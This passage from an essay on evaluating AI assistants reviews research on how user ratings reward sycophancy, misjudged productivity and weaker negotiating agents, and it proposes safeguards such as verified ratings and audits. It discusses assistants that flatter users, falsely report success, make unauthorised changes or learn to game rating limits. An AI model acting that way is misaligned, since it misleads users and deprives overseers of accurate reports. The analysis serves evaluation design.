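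The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to weaken judgement received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had in fact acted or judged against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

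The drop isn't surprising, since these cases were often identified by expressions of regret. The high ratings from people with false beliefs matter more for measurement, because they suggest that a later rating helps only if the user has discovered the problem by then. These users rated only the conversation they had, so it is also unclear whether they would have preferred a different answer. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

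Developers often train a preference model on people's choices between answers and then use its predictions as a reward signal. To test whether such a model shares the users' bias, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that weaken the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. It picked problematic answers about as often as random selection would have. This is better than you would expect from the thumbs data, but a developer can't rely on such a model to remove the problem.

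### Feeling faster

Users can also misjudge how much an assistant helped them even when it doesn't flatter them. In 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. According to Dubach's (2026) summary, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

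Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A programmer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 / 0.8). She can be right about how long she worked and still be wrong about the benefit because, like most users of an assistant, she never did the same task without it.

The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change. METR still thinks that AI probably sped programmers up by late 2025, and that the true effect could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the study. Bowley explains in *METR’s developer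 productivity research* (2026) that it was hard to form a control group because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI.

The median respondent to a survey published in May 2026 thought AI had tripled their speed (METR, 2026), which means cutting time by 67%, far more than either estimate from February. The survey covered different people and later tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much respondents exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. If so, telling raters about this gap might reduce it.

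A satisfaction survey can still ask whether people feel faster, since feeling faster may be part of what they enjoy. A developer who wants to claim that an assistant saves time needs to measure how long tasks take with and without it.

### Worse deals with similar ratings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. The agents ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know which model had represented them.

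People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with agents running Haiku, the weaker model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

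The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. The 95% confidence interval for the share preferring Opus runs from about 42% to 76%, so it is possible that nobody noticed a difference or that most people did. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus, but the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

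The fairness ratings may also hide a difference, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, people's losses as buyers would have cancelled out their losses as sellers in the ratings. Those who preferred their Haiku results weren't necessarily mistaken, since they may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

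However, participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, an advantage most users lack. Someone who sees only one result is even less likely to notice that a better agent would have got a better price.

### What users can judge

Developers should still pay attention to users' opinions. Users are the best judges of their own process preferences, because these concern things they experience directly. Only the wedding guest can say whether six questions were too many or whether a progress report reassured her. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o case partly by promising users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, since one default can't suit everyone.

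Wanting to delegate is not in itself a mistake. Sharma and colleagues count deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that go against the person's own values. By this standard, a shopkeeper who lets an assistant choose his suppliers because he would rather spend the time with customers is not harmed. A tester who marks the assistant down for not involving the shopkeeper would be replacing his preference with their own.

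Users' ratings are less authoritative when they depend on facts the users don't have. The consultant knows whether he wants to confirm each payment, but not whether the assistant left out a cheaper room. Even his preferences about process can rest on a false belief. For example, he may be happy not to receive approval requests because he believes the assistant never books non-refundable rates. If it does, the tester should tell him, ask again, and accept his answer even if it hasn't changed.

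A tester can rely on users to judge how much a question, a delay or an explanation bothers them, and on records to establish what the assistant did. When a rating and the record seem to conflict, the tester can show the user the record before assuming that the rating was wrong.

### People who give no rating

An assistant that writes, negotiates or books for its user also affects people who never rate it. In Cheng and colleagues' scenario experiments, participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply from the assistant, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The recipients were imaginary, but in a real conflict, an approving assistant could leave the other person without an apology.

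Sharma and colleagues found real conversations in which users had sent assistant-written messages to partners, former partners and relatives. Some users immediately regretted sending them, and the messages often damaged the relationship. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have reflected only the user's relief at having something to send.

In a negotiation, the user's satisfaction may come directly at the other side's expense. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The items differed, so this gap doesn't measure exactly how much buyers with Haiku lost, but it shows why a seller's five-star rating can't measure how well the market served everyone in it.

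A developer can ask some recipients whether a message was clear, accurate and welcome. When asking would be intrusive, other people can read the messages as if they had received them. Complaints and requests for correction are also informative. But simply averaging the recipient's rating with the user's would be a mistake. A tenant who disputes a rent increase doesn't need to please the landlord, and an assistant that gave in to every objection would serve her badly. It makes more sense to limit how the assistant may treat other people, for example by banning invented facts and threats, and to let it pursue the user's interests within those limits.

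### Safeguards

Each of the following safeguards catches some of these problems and misses others.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting success and satisfaction separately | Ratings that rise while the work gets no better | Harm that the success check doesn't cover |
| Verified and delayed ratings | Mistakes and costs that the user discovers later | False beliefs, and better results the user never saw |
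| Limits that no rating can offset | Known kinds of unacceptable conduct | Conduct that nobody thought to forbid |
| Audits of the assistant's claims | False reports and actions it didn't mention | Flattery and one-sided advice |

Developers who report success and satisfaction separately may find it helpful to show the average rating of failed runs too. Suppose a new version succeeds as often as the old one, but the average rating of its failed runs rises from 2.5 to 3.5 stars. The new version may be explaining its failures more helpfully or hiding them. The developer has to read some of these runs to find out which.

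A developer using verified ratings has to decide how many runs to check. Suppose the developer trains on ratings like those of the failed runs in *PersonaCUABench* (3.47 with a misleading final message, 3.13 with an accurate one) but replaces the rating with a 1 whenever a check finds a misleading report. If *q* is the share of runs checked, a misleading report receives 3.47 − 2.47*q* on average. This is lower than the 3.13 for an accurate report when *q* exceeds 0.34 / 2.47, or about 14%.

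User ratings can give an assistant a strong incentive to report success falsely. If users give two stars to an honest report of failure and five to a false report of success, the developer has to check more than 75% of runs to remove that incentive, assuming each false report it finds counts as one star. If it checks only 10%, it has to count each one as less than −25 stars. The star scale doesn't go that low, so the developer needs a separate penalty or a firm limit.

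A version that breaks a limit of this kind fails, however much users like it. After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when comparisons with users look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. For an assistant with tools, the limits could forbid paying without authorisation and reporting a booking that doesn't exist. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 random runs without one. The assistant that learned to discourage travel instead of lying shows why the list of limits needs regular revision.

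An audit compares the assistant's final message with the logs and with the state of the world. The auditor marks each statement, such as "I cancelled the old room", as true, false or impossible to verify. The auditor then looks for every action and cost that the message left out, because an accurate message can still omit a change the user would have objected to, like the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*.

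Half of the audited runs could be a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The other half could be runs where a false report is most likely or most harmful, such as those with a failed tool call and a five-star rating. Auditors should also sample users who depend heavily on the assistant. If it misleads 2% of users in every conversation, 150 random conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one of those users, but the auditor still has to recognise the problem. Auditors can test for flattery by presenting the same dispute twice, once from each person's side. The assistant fails if it tells both people they were right, even if both give it five stars.
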